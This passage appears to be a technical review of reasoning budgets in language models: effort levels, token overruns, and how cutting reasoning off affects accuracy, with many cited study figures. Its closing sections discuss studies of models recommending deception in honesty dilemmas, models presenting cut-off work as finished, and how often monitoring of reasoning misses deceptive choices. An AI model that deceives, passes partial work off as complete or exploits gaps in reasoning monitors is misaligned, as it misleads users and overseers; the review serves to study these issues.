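Reasoning models follow instructions about their answers far better than instructions about their thinking. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with simple instructions, such as to use only French or to avoid commas, and applied each instruction once to the reasoning and once to the answer. On average, six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters complied in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of reasoning traces.

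Compliance varied greatly with the kind of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, so instructions can affect its reasoning. But none of the six models ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format. A model can choose a language at the start and stay with it, but to keep to a length limit it must track how much it has written and then stop.

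One of the instructions was a word limit. Kwon and colleagues set it so that only a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's traces would meet it by chance, and they chose that model because its reasoning is usually the shortest. In an extreme example, DeepSeek-R1 is told to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. It first restates the instruction, which already takes more than five words, then answers correctly.

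Compliance was generally lower on question sets that were harder for the models. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78 across the six models, although each model's figure comes from only five question sets. If length limits follow the same pattern, a model is most likely to exceed its budget on the problems where its reasoning takes the most compute.

Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again helped, especially with the word limit. The improvement may not reflect better control, because the model could see its previous attempt and often needed less reasoning the second time. An operator would also pay for both attempts.

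Kwon and colleagues then trained gpt-oss-20b on reasoning they had rewritten to follow the instructions. A small amount of training improved compliance with most instructions but worsened compliance with the word limit. With more training, the model met the word limit 38% of the time, and its overall accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%. L1's training was much more successful, perhaps because it rewarded the model for both solving the problem and matching a length, instead of having it imitate shortened text.

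### Tokens used at each effort level

An effort level doesn't set a number to meet, so the test is whether higher levels produce more thinking. On average, they usually do. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate computers, gives the average number of thinking tokens for several commercial models:

| Model | Per call, low | Per call, medium | Per call, high | Per task, low | Per task, high |
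|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 236 | 449 | 446 | 3,945 | 8,826 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65 | 231 | 253 | 704 | 4,266 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83 | 166 | 233 | 1,079 | 4,237 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 58 | 94 | 301 | 1,354 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 54 | 140 | 289 | 1,994 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 57 | 143 | 243 | 1,760 |

The steps between thinking levels are uneven. Gemini 3.5 Flash does about the same amount of thinking at medium and high. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Gemini 3.5 Flash uses slightly more tokens per call at low than Gemini 3.7 Flash uses at high.

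Counting tokens per call understates the effect of the thinking setting on a whole task. Gemini 3.6 Flash used 3.9 times as many thinking tokens per call at the high setting as at the low one, but 6.1 times as many per task, because it also made more calls.

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found the same ordering in a language task. No model used fewer thinking tokens on average when its effort level rose, but the models' highest averages ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 at max to 7,611 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh.

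Even on a problem as small as tic-tac-toe, a high reasoning level can use many tokens, and the choice of model can matter more than the level. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), GPT-5 nano used about 1,055 output tokens per move at low, 3,527 at medium and 7,248 at high, while its share of optimal moves rose from 73% to 88%. The larger GPT-5 mini made 92% of its moves optimally at high and used only 1,899 tokens per move.

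The amount of thinking on individual calls can overlap a lot between effort levels, even when the averages differ. In the *CLASHarness* tests, GPT-5.6 Luna did no thinking on 29% of its calls at high effort, a slightly larger share than at low effort.

### How far single calls stray from the average

Usage can also vary widely within one level. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times each at high effort and recorded the cost of every call, which depends mostly on the number of output tokens. Moon also ran other models once per problem at their default levels:

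| Model and level | Median cost | 95th percentile | Most expensive call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 1.8 cents | 5.1 cents | 8.9 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 4.2 cents | 31.7 cents | 58.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 10.5 cents | 72.7 cents | 198.9 cents |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the most expensive call cost 14 times the median. Some of this variation reflects differences in difficulty, but the cost also varied between calls on the same problem. On one problem, which Moon picked out after seeing the results, the cheapest call cost less than a tenth of a cent and the most expensive cost 39 cents, about 600 times as much. Only the most expensive call gave the correct answer, so a strict limit might have saved money but lost that answer.

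Moon also sent the same 150 requests without specifying an effort level. Anthropic documents "high" as the default, so the level should have been the same, but these requests cost 7.0 cents on average instead of 8.0. The medians were almost equal, so the gap came mostly from the more expensive calls. Moon put the explicit requests first in each pair, so a change in the service over time could also explain the gap. An operator comparing two settings on a similar sample could easily mistake a few long calls for an effect of the setting.

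Models differ widely in how many tokens they use at the top of their range. *OckBench* (2025) found that Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave many very long responses to mathematics problems, with averages of about 53,000 and 88,000 tokens, respectively. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting averaged 6,700 tokens. As problems got harder, the GPT models' usage rose steadily, while the Gemini models' usage jumped to the generation limit.

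### User reports of runaway thinking

The forum post *thinkingLevel* describes much larger overruns. A developer logged 391 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash over two days in June 2026 and found 36 that used more than 60,000 thinking tokens. One of them used 63,853 thinking tokens on a 42-token prompt asking for the address of a page on a company's website, and produced no answer.

Nobody has independently verified these figures. The developer set the level to low only partway through the two days, after noticing the problem, so it is unclear from the log how many of the 36 calls ran at low. One company's workload isn't enough to estimate how common the problem is, and people with ordinary bills have little reason to post. The cause is also unclear from this sample. It might be a loop, a fault in the search tool or a counting error.

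A second user reported nine examples from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two of them used about 62,900 thinking tokens each at the low thinking setting, while none of the nine used more than 1,339 at medium. If the figures are right, they suggest that a model's longest reasoning can be longer at a lower setting than at a higher one, but nine selected examples can't establish that.

Hidden thinking is hard to measure because outsiders usually depend on the provider's own figures. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a developer set GPT-5.4's effort to "none" and capped the output at 100 tokens. OpenAI's system reported 100 thinking tokens and returned no answer. Another forum member reproduced the result, but a third argued that the system labels any unfinished answer as thinking. A customer who can't see the tokens has no direct way to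 tell whether the model ignored the setting or the system mislabeled its answer, and the two problems need different fixes.

### Good averages and guarantees

A guarantee has to hold on every call, and a good average doesn't ensure that, as Qwen3-8B's overruns at 1,024 tokens show. Even after Wen and colleagues trained their model with budgets, it went over 2,000 tokens on one in five MATH-500 problems.

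A test with no overruns is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If an operator sees none in n independent calls, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kraishan saw none in 650 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the 1,024 ceiling, which would put the rate below about 0.46% if the calls were independent. At 100,000 calls a day, that would still allow up to about 460 overruns. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the 650 calls repeated 65 prompts ten times each and so weren't independent.

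Moon faced the same difficulty and declined to estimate the 99th percentile of cost from only 30 problems. None of the 360 calls in the main experiment reached the 64,000-token cap, but in an earlier trial, some calls on one AIME problem reached it without giving an answer.

Overruns may also cluster on particular inputs, such as Moon's one problem or the dense document pages that made the vLLM user's model loop. An operator who tests a budget on a month of routine requests could see no overruns until a batch of unusual requests arrives.

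## What cutting reasoning off does to the correctness of answers

Models often think for longer than the prompt allows, so an operator who needs a firm limit has to cut some of the reasoning off. The effect on answers depends first on how the operator does this. A cap on total output may leave no answer, while inserting a marker that ends the reasoning makes the model answer from partial work. Researchers call both methods truncation, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their results.

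### Answers that never arrive

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who deserved credit for disputed inventions such as the radio and the telephone. They limited most of the models to 1,500 output tokens per response. GLM-5.1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, because it often used all its tokens on thinking. The answers would usually have fit within the limit, since responses across the eleven models averaged about 700 tokens.

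When Guey and colleagues turned thinking off, GLM-5.1's share of complete answers rose to about 95%. The share for another reasoning model, MiniMax-M2.7, rose from about 80% to 99%, but they also raised its cap to 3,000 tokens, so turning thinking off may not account for the whole improvement.

A model must complete its answer to get it right, though a complete answer can still be wrong. The audit called for 6,900 responses from each model. At GLM-5.1's completion rate of 23%, more than 5,300 of its responses would have been unusable, and a researcher who scored those as errors would have badly underestimated the model's knowledge. Guey and colleagues advise checking how often each model completes its answers before starting a large test.

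### Separating finished runs from cut-off runs

*The Coupling Tax* gives a simple formula for the accuracy of a model under a cap:

accuracy = share finished × accuracy when finished + share cut off × accuracy when cut off

The formula is true by definition, but it separates two causes of a low score. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 questions in GSM8K with thinking on and a total output cap of 512 tokens. It finished 37.4% of them and got 99.0% of those right. The cap cut off the other 62.6%, and the scoring program counted 31.8% of those as right. The overall accuracy was therefore

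0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

The model finished about 493 questions and got 488 right. It did not finish about 826, and the program marked 263 of those as right. With thinking off and the same cap, the model scored 93.1% and used only 152 tokens on average.

Some unfinished runs were scored as correct because the scoring program took the last number in the text when it found no marked answer. In a grade-school problem, that number is sometimes the answer. A user would have received no answer in most of these cases, so the 37.0% from finished runs is a better guide to what users would experience.

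According to *The Coupling Tax*, accuracy would fall below 6% without such rules for picking out an answer. The finished runs alone contribute more than that, so many finished responses must also have lacked the markers the program looked for. The 6% figure therefore reflects formatting as much as the cap.

The formula can also be turned round to find how many runs must finish before thinking is worth having. To match 93.1%, with the other figures unchanged, the share finished would have to be

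(93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 91%

Thinking caught up in accuracy at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where responses averaged 744 tokens. The cap had to be almost three times the average because a minority of questions took many more tokens than the rest.

### How much of the gap the cut causes

Finished runs were 67 percentage points more accurate than cut-off runs, but the cut didn't cause all of that difference. Harder questions usually take longer, so the cap mostly cut off runs on questions that the model was more likely to get wrong anyway. Isolating the effect of the cut requires comparing accuracy on the same questions with and without it.

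The GSM8K figures allow a rough version of that comparison. With thinking and a 2,048-token cap, the model scored about 93%. Because the software always chose the highest-scoring token, runs that finished within 512 tokens would come out the same under the higher cap and still contribute 37.0 points. The other 56 points must come from questions that the 512-token cap cut off, so the model got about 90% of those right under the higher cap. On this estimate, about 9 points of the gap come from difficulty and about 58 from the cut.

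GSM8K is easy for this model. Long runs on competition problems are often wrong even without a limit, so difficulty would probably account for more of the gap there.

*The Coupling Tax* also reports that larger models lose more at a given cap, but the longer reasoning of the newer model generation is a likelier cause than size. With 512 tokens, the newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% with thinking and 95.5% without, and it finished less than 1% of its runs within the cap. Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation as Qwen3-8B, scored 60.0% with thinking on a sample of 120 questions, slightly above the 8B model's 56.9% on the full set.

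### Whether partial reasoning is worse than none

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model does worse with part of its reasoning than with none. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on AIME problems. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. They did the same with the models told to answer directly, without written reasoning.

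| Model | Share of usual tokens | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, cut-off reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |

Grok 4.1 was far less sensitive to the cuts. It scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 97% with 70%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored zero with a tenth. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had 30 problems. If so, Gemini fell from 20 correct answers to 5, which is too large a drop to be chance.

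Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models. Cutting reasoning off can leave a variable without a value or an argument without a conclusion, and a model that has to answer at that point may make up the missing part. A model that answers without reasoning first avoids this problem.

A simpler explanation is that many of the cut-off responses contained no answer. Su and colleagues don't specify whether their software prompted a model to answer when it reached the limit. If it only stopped the output, the comparison is between models that had room to answer and models that didn't. The scores of zero fit this explanation better, because a misled model should still be right occasionally. Gemini also scored zero at the 30% and 50% limits when it had to reason in plain-language comments, but 43% and 47% when it reasoned in code.

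A test that gets an answer from every run can distinguish between the two explanations. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cut off Qwen3-14B's reasoning on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. At each cutoff point, they ended the thinking and recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability. If a run had already finished, they used the answer it had given.

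| Thinking allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| No limit | 76.8% |

In Carlon and colleagues' experiments, partial reasoning led to more accurate answers than no reasoning at every length tested. The content of the reasoning mattered, because accuracy fell by 17.8 points when they replaced it with reasoning about a different question. Cutting reasoning off may still mislead the model on particular questions.

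Results on open-ended mathematics are more mixed. *The Coupling Tax* includes 106 hard MATH500 problems on which every run hit a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens. Scoring the cut-off text gave an accuracy of 10.4%. Accuracy rose to 35.8% when the model was given the same partial reasoning in a separate pass, with thinking off and up to 256 tokens for an answer. That limit left room for some extra working, so the model may have solved part of the problem in the second pass.

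On all 500 problems, a system that used this second pass scored 67.2% with up to 2,048 thinking tokens. The model scored 68.4% without thinking at all, so the partial reasoning didn't help, though it did no clear harm. With up to 4,096 thinking tokens, the system scored 74.0%, against 68.6% without thinking. Xu and colleagues found with Elastic Reasoning that training on cut-off reasoning can improve answers further at small budgets.

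### How much of the reasoning a question needs

If a model usually reaches its answer well before it stops reasoning, cutting off the rest should reduce accuracy only slightly. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a pilot for a training method called Just-Enough Thinking. The researchers first let a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters finish its reasoning on MATH500, which took 2,391 tokens on average. They then kept only the first part of each piece of reasoning and added a sentence, in the model's voice, saying that it had enough information to answer.

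When given the first 75% of its reasoning, the model correctly answered more than 90% of the questions it had originally got right. With the first 50%, it correctly answered about three-quarters of those questions, and with the first 25%, nearly half. Some answers that had been wrong became right, more often with earlier cuts.

Han and colleagues conclude that the essential information accumulates early and that later steps contribute little. Their results from keeping 75% of the reasoning support this, but those from keeping 50% don't. The same DeepSeek model scores about 94% on MATH500 in another study, so losing a quarter of its correct answers would lower its score by about 23 points. Correcting every wrong answer would add only 6, so cutting the reasoning in half would lower the overall score by at least 17 points.

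How early a model's answer stops changing depends heavily on the kind of question. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, forced a 32-billion-parameter model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded the point after which its answer no longer changed. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, that point was most often near the start of the reasoning. It was most often about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH500, and about 90% on GPQA Diamond and AIME.

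One rule for stopping early ended the thinking once the model had given the same forced answer several times in a row. The rule cut tokens by 37% on NaturalQuestions, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4%, but on AIME 2024 it cut tokens by 82% and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 13.3%. A stable answer isn't necessarily correct, because a model that is a fifth of the way through a hard problem can repeat the same wrong guess several times.

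These studies cut reasoning off after a share of each run's length, or at a point that depends on the run. A fixed token limit instead leaves short runs intact and removes most of each long one. It therefore keeps the smallest share of the reasoning on the questions where the answer settles latest.

### Stopping at the best moment

In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) forced Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer at the end of every sentence of its reasoning, then used the correct answers to pick the best stopping point. Across mathematics and tool-calling tasks, stopping there raised accuracy by 8 points on average and cut thinking tokens by 72%.

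Nobody can pick stopping points this way in real use, so they also devised a practical rule. At the end of each sentence, the software compares the probability of the end marker with that of the likeliest other token. It stops the thinking when

ln(probability of the likeliest other token / probability of the end marker) ≤ 0.1

Since e<sup>0.1</sup> is about 1.105, the software stops the thinking once the other token is at most 10.5% more likely than the marker. For example, if the model gave "Wait" a probability of 40%, the software would stop the thinking if the marker had a probability of 37%, but not if it had 30%.

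| Question set | Usual thinking tokens | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, usual thinking | Accuracy, practical rule | Accuracy, best stop in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,578 | 92.6% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 6,360 | 56.4% | 95.3% | 95.9% | 99.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 19,284 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 63.7% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21,317 | 3.3% | 72.5% | 59.2% | 93.3% |

The hindsight figures overstate what a good stopping rule could achieve. A long run has hundreds of sentences, and the method counts a question as solved if the answer forced after any one of them is correct, even by luck. The figures do show that models sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it, as in Ghosal and colleagues' example of the house sale.

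The practical rule worked well on the two easier sets, where it saved more than a fifth of the thinking tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. On both AIME sets, however, accuracy fell by about 13 points. Song and colleagues had chosen the threshold of 0.1 by testing this same model on other mathematics problems, so a poor match between model and threshold probably doesn't explain the drop. Other models did better on AIME. Qwen3-32B scored about the same on both sets as it did without the rule, and Qwen3-14B gained 6 points on one and lost 3 on the other.

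Removing reasoning lowers scores far more on harder problems. In the column without thinking, this model scores 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and more than 70 points lower on AIME 2024. A forced stop at 2,000 tokens would not shorten the average GSM8K run, but it would keep only about a tenth of the average AIME run.

### When a cut raises the score

The strongest case for a forced stop comes from models that often fail to stop by themselves. Twist and colleagues forced the end marker at budgets from 0 to 28,000 thinking tokens, in steps of 4,000. They capped total output at 32,000 tokens, so even the largest budget left at least 4,000 for the program. They averaged the results over six sets of coding tasks.

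CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA programming model, gained almost 20 points at its best budget. It had the most room to improve because it ran out of tokens before it finished thinking in more than 45% of tasks, even with the most helpful prompt. Three other small models also beat their usual scores. For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand thinking tokens and then levelled off.

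One model, OpenReason-7B, did best on average with no thinking. But on the harder programming tasks, OpenReason-7B, CodeReason-7B and the two larger Qwen models generally benefited from more thinking before the cut. On short questions about what a piece of code does, the Qwen models got most of the benefit of thinking within a few thousand tokens.

The forced stop also reduced the number of output tokens used per correct answer. Llama-R1-8B used about 300,000 in its usual mode and 61,000 at its best budget. Twist and colleagues chose each model's best budget after seeing the scores, so an operator who had to choose beforehand should expect a smaller reduction.

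The runs that the forced stop helped in this experiment would otherwise have hit the 32,000-token cap, a harsher cut, and produced no program. In their pilot, by contrast, Han and colleagues cut off a model that was going to finish.

### Weighing rescued answers against spoiled ones

The studies are easier to reconcile if a forced stop is treated as having two separate effects. It rescues some runs that would never have finished, and it spoils some that would have finished later with a correct answer. It raises the score when

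share never finishing × their accuracy after the cut > share finishing late × drop in their accuracy

Suppose 40% of a model's runs would never finish, and forcing the model to answer gets 25% of those right. Another 30% would finish after the cutoff, and stopping them early lowers their accuracy from 60% to 35%. The overall score gains 10 points from the first group and loses 7.5 from the second, for a net rise of 2.5. If only 5% of runs would never finish, the gain shrinks to 1.25 points and the score falls by 6.25. These figures are invented, but the first case resembles CodeReason-7B and the second resembles a larger model that rarely loops.

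Hard problems make some models loop, so cutting reasoning off can rescue more runs. But models also settle on their answers later on these problems, which makes an early cut more damaging. A later cut gives runs that would have finished time to do so and still stops most loops, but every looping run uses more tokens.

The number of runs rescued and the number lost also depend on whether the model gives an answer after the cut. If the software doesn't insert an end marker or a stop message, no runs are rescued, and every run that would have finished late is lost. This is the case in the GLM-5.1 audit, and possibly in *Broken Chains*.

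### Whether lower effort gives better early answers

When reasoning is cut off early, a model on low effort often gives a better answer than the same model on high effort. At low effort, the model may reason more efficiently from the start, or it may reason in the same way but stop sooner.

Carlon and colleagues tested this with the two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They ran each question at low, medium and high effort. They then cut off the high-effort run at the length where the lower-effort run had stopped on its own, and compared the answers from the two runs. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points in all eight comparisons, though the wrong ones often came with very high confidence.

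That comparison favors lower effort because the lower-effort run has always finished on its own, while the high-effort run is usually still partway through. Carlon and colleagues therefore also stopped every run at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs had finished. Each group contributes to the overall difference its share of the pairs multiplied by the difference in accuracy within it. For example, a group with half the pairs and a 20-point lead for lower effort would contribute 10 points.

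| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to lower effort's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still thinking | +3.4 to +15.8 |
| Both still thinking | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 |

Most of the lead for lower effort came from finishing sooner. Among pairs where both runs were still reasoning, the differences were small, went in both directions and could all have been due to chance. Lower effort therefore doesn't seem to make gpt-oss reason much better in its first 512 tokens. High effort can be more accurate when it has enough time to finish.

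With a limit of 512 tokens, an operator gets more correct answers by running the model at low effort than by running it at high effort and cutting off its reasoning. This doesn't imply that low effort would match high effort on problems that need longer reasoning.

Prompting alone changed the early reasoning in one case. Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize having a usable answer early. With a limit of 512 tokens, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the typical length of its reasoning fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0) among pairs of runs in which neither had finished. At 2,048 tokens the advantage was only about 1 point, which could be chance.

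Stating a token limit in the prompt shortened the reasoning by 12% to 17% but had no consistent effect on accuracy when the reasoning was cut off at a given point. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens barely changed the length of the reasoning, which on GPQA Diamond went from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Telling the model exactly where the software would stop it also made no measurable difference.

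### How far a fixed cut falls short of a well-timed one

An operator can choose whether a model thinks at all, set a limit in advance or use software to choose a stopping point during the run. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, calculated the best that each approach could achieve. They used six open models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 runs per question. At intervals of about 256 tokens, they cut the thinking off and sampled 16 answers to measure accuracy at each possible stopping point. They released the measurements as a benchmark, OTBench.

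For each approach, they found the stopping points that gave the highest average accuracy for a given average number of tokens. Suppose two runs on the same question would each end on their own after 8,000 tokens, and one reaches the right answer at 1,000 and the other at 5,000. Letting both finish uses 16,000 tokens in total. The lowest shared limit that gets both right is 5,000, which uses 10,000 in total. Stopping each run as soon as it reaches the right answer uses 6,000. If the first run abandons its correct answer at 3,000 tokens, no shared limit gets both right.

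With full thinking, the models scored 72.3% on average. The table shows the share of the usual tokens that each approach needs to match that score, and the highest accuracy it can reach with any number of thinking tokens.

| How the stopping point is chosen | Tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Think in full or not at all, chosen for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
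| Token limit chosen for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Stopping point chosen for each run | 14.2% | about 81% |

A fixed limit could in principle save almost two-thirds of the tokens without lowering accuracy. But it needs about two and a half times as many tokens as well-timed stops, and its best score is about 5 points lower. It does worse because the most accurate point to stop varies between runs, even when the same model answers the same question. The share of thinking that came after that point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two such runs.

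Real fixed limits would do worse than the table suggests. Guan and colleagues allowed a different limit for every question and chose it using the correct answers. An operator who sets 4,000 tokens for all requests has neither advantage, and software that decides during the run doesn't know the right answer either. Guan and colleagues tested three published methods, one of each kind, including ThinkBrake, and all three fell below the best possible results for their approach. The token counts also leave out any computation a method uses to decide when to stop.

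Estimates of the accuracy a model could reach by stopping at the best possible point are probably too high. Guan and colleagues report that 64.3% of thinking tokens come after a run first reaches its highest measured accuracy, and accuracy ends up 9 points below that peak. But each measurement uses only 16 sampled answers, and an average run has around 30 measurements. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout such a run, the highest of 30 independent measurements would still average about 75%. The apparent loss was 17 points on GPQA Diamond, where a model can guess among four options, and under 2 points on MATH500, where guesses are rarely correct.

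## What cutting reasoning off does to honesty and stated confidence

A forced stop can make a model answer before it has solved the problem. If the answer comes with a warning or a low stated confidence, the user can check it or look elsewhere. How models present such answers involves four questions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others:

- Does the model say that software cut its thinking short? None of the studies described above or below measured this directly.
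- Does a model that reasons less deceive more? One large study bears on this, but it mainly compares reasoning with immediate answers.
- Does stated confidence still match accuracy? Three studies seem to conflict, and only one of them ended the thinking partway.
- What does a model do when it can read that its budget is too small? Anthropic describes the behavior but gives no rates.

### Whether a model admits that it was cut off

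A simple, direct test would be to run the same questions with and without a forced stop, let the model answer in its own words, and count how often it mentions that its work is incomplete. Twist, Han, Song and their colleagues all made models answer from partial reasoning, but scored only whether the answers were right.

Models probably won't often warn that their reasoning was cut off, because the forced end marker is the same token that they would have picked to finish normally, and the text doesn't show that the software chose it. A model might infer a cut from a sentence that breaks off halfway, but NVIDIA's version removes some of that evidence by letting the model finish its sentence.

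Text inserted at the cut can also steer the model away from warning that its reasoning is unfinished. Han and colleagues added a sentence in the model's voice saying that it had enough information to answer, which often wasn't true. A phrase such as "Final answer:" prompts the model for only a result. NVIDIA's training on truncated reasoning may also teach a model to answer as though it had finished reasoning.

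An operator can warn users that reasoning was cut off without relying on the model for the warning. The code that forces the end-of-thinking marker can record which answers it did this for, and the operator can show a notice with them.

Even when a model finishes reasoning, its answer may not come from that reasoning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, half of them with thinking on, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. In one typical run, the thinking covered walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned where the car was parked only once, without pursuing it.

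Jo also tried to detect the recommendation before it appeared in the text, using a second model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. The sample is small, and the second model's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. If the finding holds up, a model may lean toward an answer well before its reasoning ends, and a late cut would often leave that answer unchanged.

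### Whether less reasoning means more deception

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in *Think Before You Lie* (2026) whether models recommend honesty when it would leave the user worse off. In one example from their new dataset, DoubleBind, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The user can either accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers also added similar losses to an existing set of dilemmas, DailyDilemmas.

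They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. In one condition, they read the model's probabilities for the two options immediately after the dilemma. In the other, the model reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no length limit, before choosing. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash at its low, medium and high thinking levels.

Yuan and colleagues found that models favored the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and less often when honesty had greater downsides. Reasoning made the honest option more likely across the model families, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. They chart the increase for each model and reasoning length but give no overall average in the main text.

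Gemini 3 Flash was also more honest when it reasoned, but the thinking level made a negligible difference. Of everything the study tested, thinking levels are the closest to a setting that operators use, so there is little reason here to fear that lowering the level makes a model more deceptive.

Some of the gain in honesty may come from a weaker order bias rather than from moral reflection. The models tended to favor whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened that tendency. Because the order was random, the bias would have pulled choices toward an even split, so weakening it would raise an honesty rate of 80%. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty rose in nearly all settings whichever option came last.

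The study also measures the advice a model gives, not whether the model is honest about its own work. A model could recommend correcting the manager and still present its own guess as a conclusion.

### How well the reasoning predicts the choice

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning explains the choice. They took reasoning from Gemma 3 27B, half of it leading to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones, and cut it off just before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the choice from the remaining text, which averaged about 1,000 words. It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest and about 53% when it was deceptive.

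The reasoning is better evidence than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive cases but only 3% of the honest ones, so it was right about 75% of the time overall, and its predictions of deception were nearly always correct. But it missed almost half of the deceptive recommendations, because the reasoning before them didn't suggest deception.

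A second version of the test kept the first 1,000 words of each piece of reasoning, which sometimes included the decision:

| Model that reasoned | Honest choices predicted | Deceptive choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99% | 81% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 93% | 73% |

Anyone who monitors reasoning for signs of deception would therefore miss a fair number of cases even when the reasoning is complete.

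Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps partly by disturbing the model's internal state. Deceptive answers flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new response or added random noise to the model's internal numbers. In their view, honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's possible states, and a model that writes more text has more chances to move into it.

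A difference in flip rates doesn't prove this. Suppose a model first gives 80 honest answers and 20 deceptive ones, and a disturbance then replaces every answer with a new one that has an 80% chance of being honest. On average, 16 of the 20 deceptive answers and 16 of the 80 honest ones would flip. Deceptive answers would flip at four times the rate of honest ones, yet the total would still be 80 honest and 20 deceptive. The overall rise in honesty must therefore have another cause besides the less common answers being less stable.

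### Why an immediate answer is not a midway cut

The main comparison doesn't test whether cutting reasoning off makes models more deceptive. A model that answers at once has no partial reasoning to mislead it, whereas an interrupted model has to answer from whatever it has written. Gemma usually listed the advantages and disadvantages of honesty, then those of deception, before deciding. If it were cut off after the disadvantages of honesty, it would have just listed reasons not to tell the truth, but would not yet have listed any reasons not to lie.

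The short reasoning conditions also differ from cutting reasoning off, because a model told to reason for four sentences can plan to finish in four. A model cut off four sentences into an intended 60 has probably only restated the problem. In some cases, the request to reason was enough to change a deceptive answer to an honest one before the model had written any reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing a midway cut by forcing an answer after every sentence of reasoning, in cases where the immediate answer and the reasoned answer differed. The forced answers stayed honest for longer runs of sentences than they stayed deceptive, and models usually settled on their final choice long before they stopped reasoning.

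This suggests that a late cut would change few choices. An early cut could preserve an answer that the model was about to abandon, whether deceptive or honest. The researchers selected equal numbers of changes from deceptive to honest and from honest to deceptive, so the experiment can't show which kind an early cut would prevent more often in ordinary use. Since reasoning increased honesty overall, early cuts would probably reduce that gain, but by an unknown amount.

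### Confidence when thinking ends early

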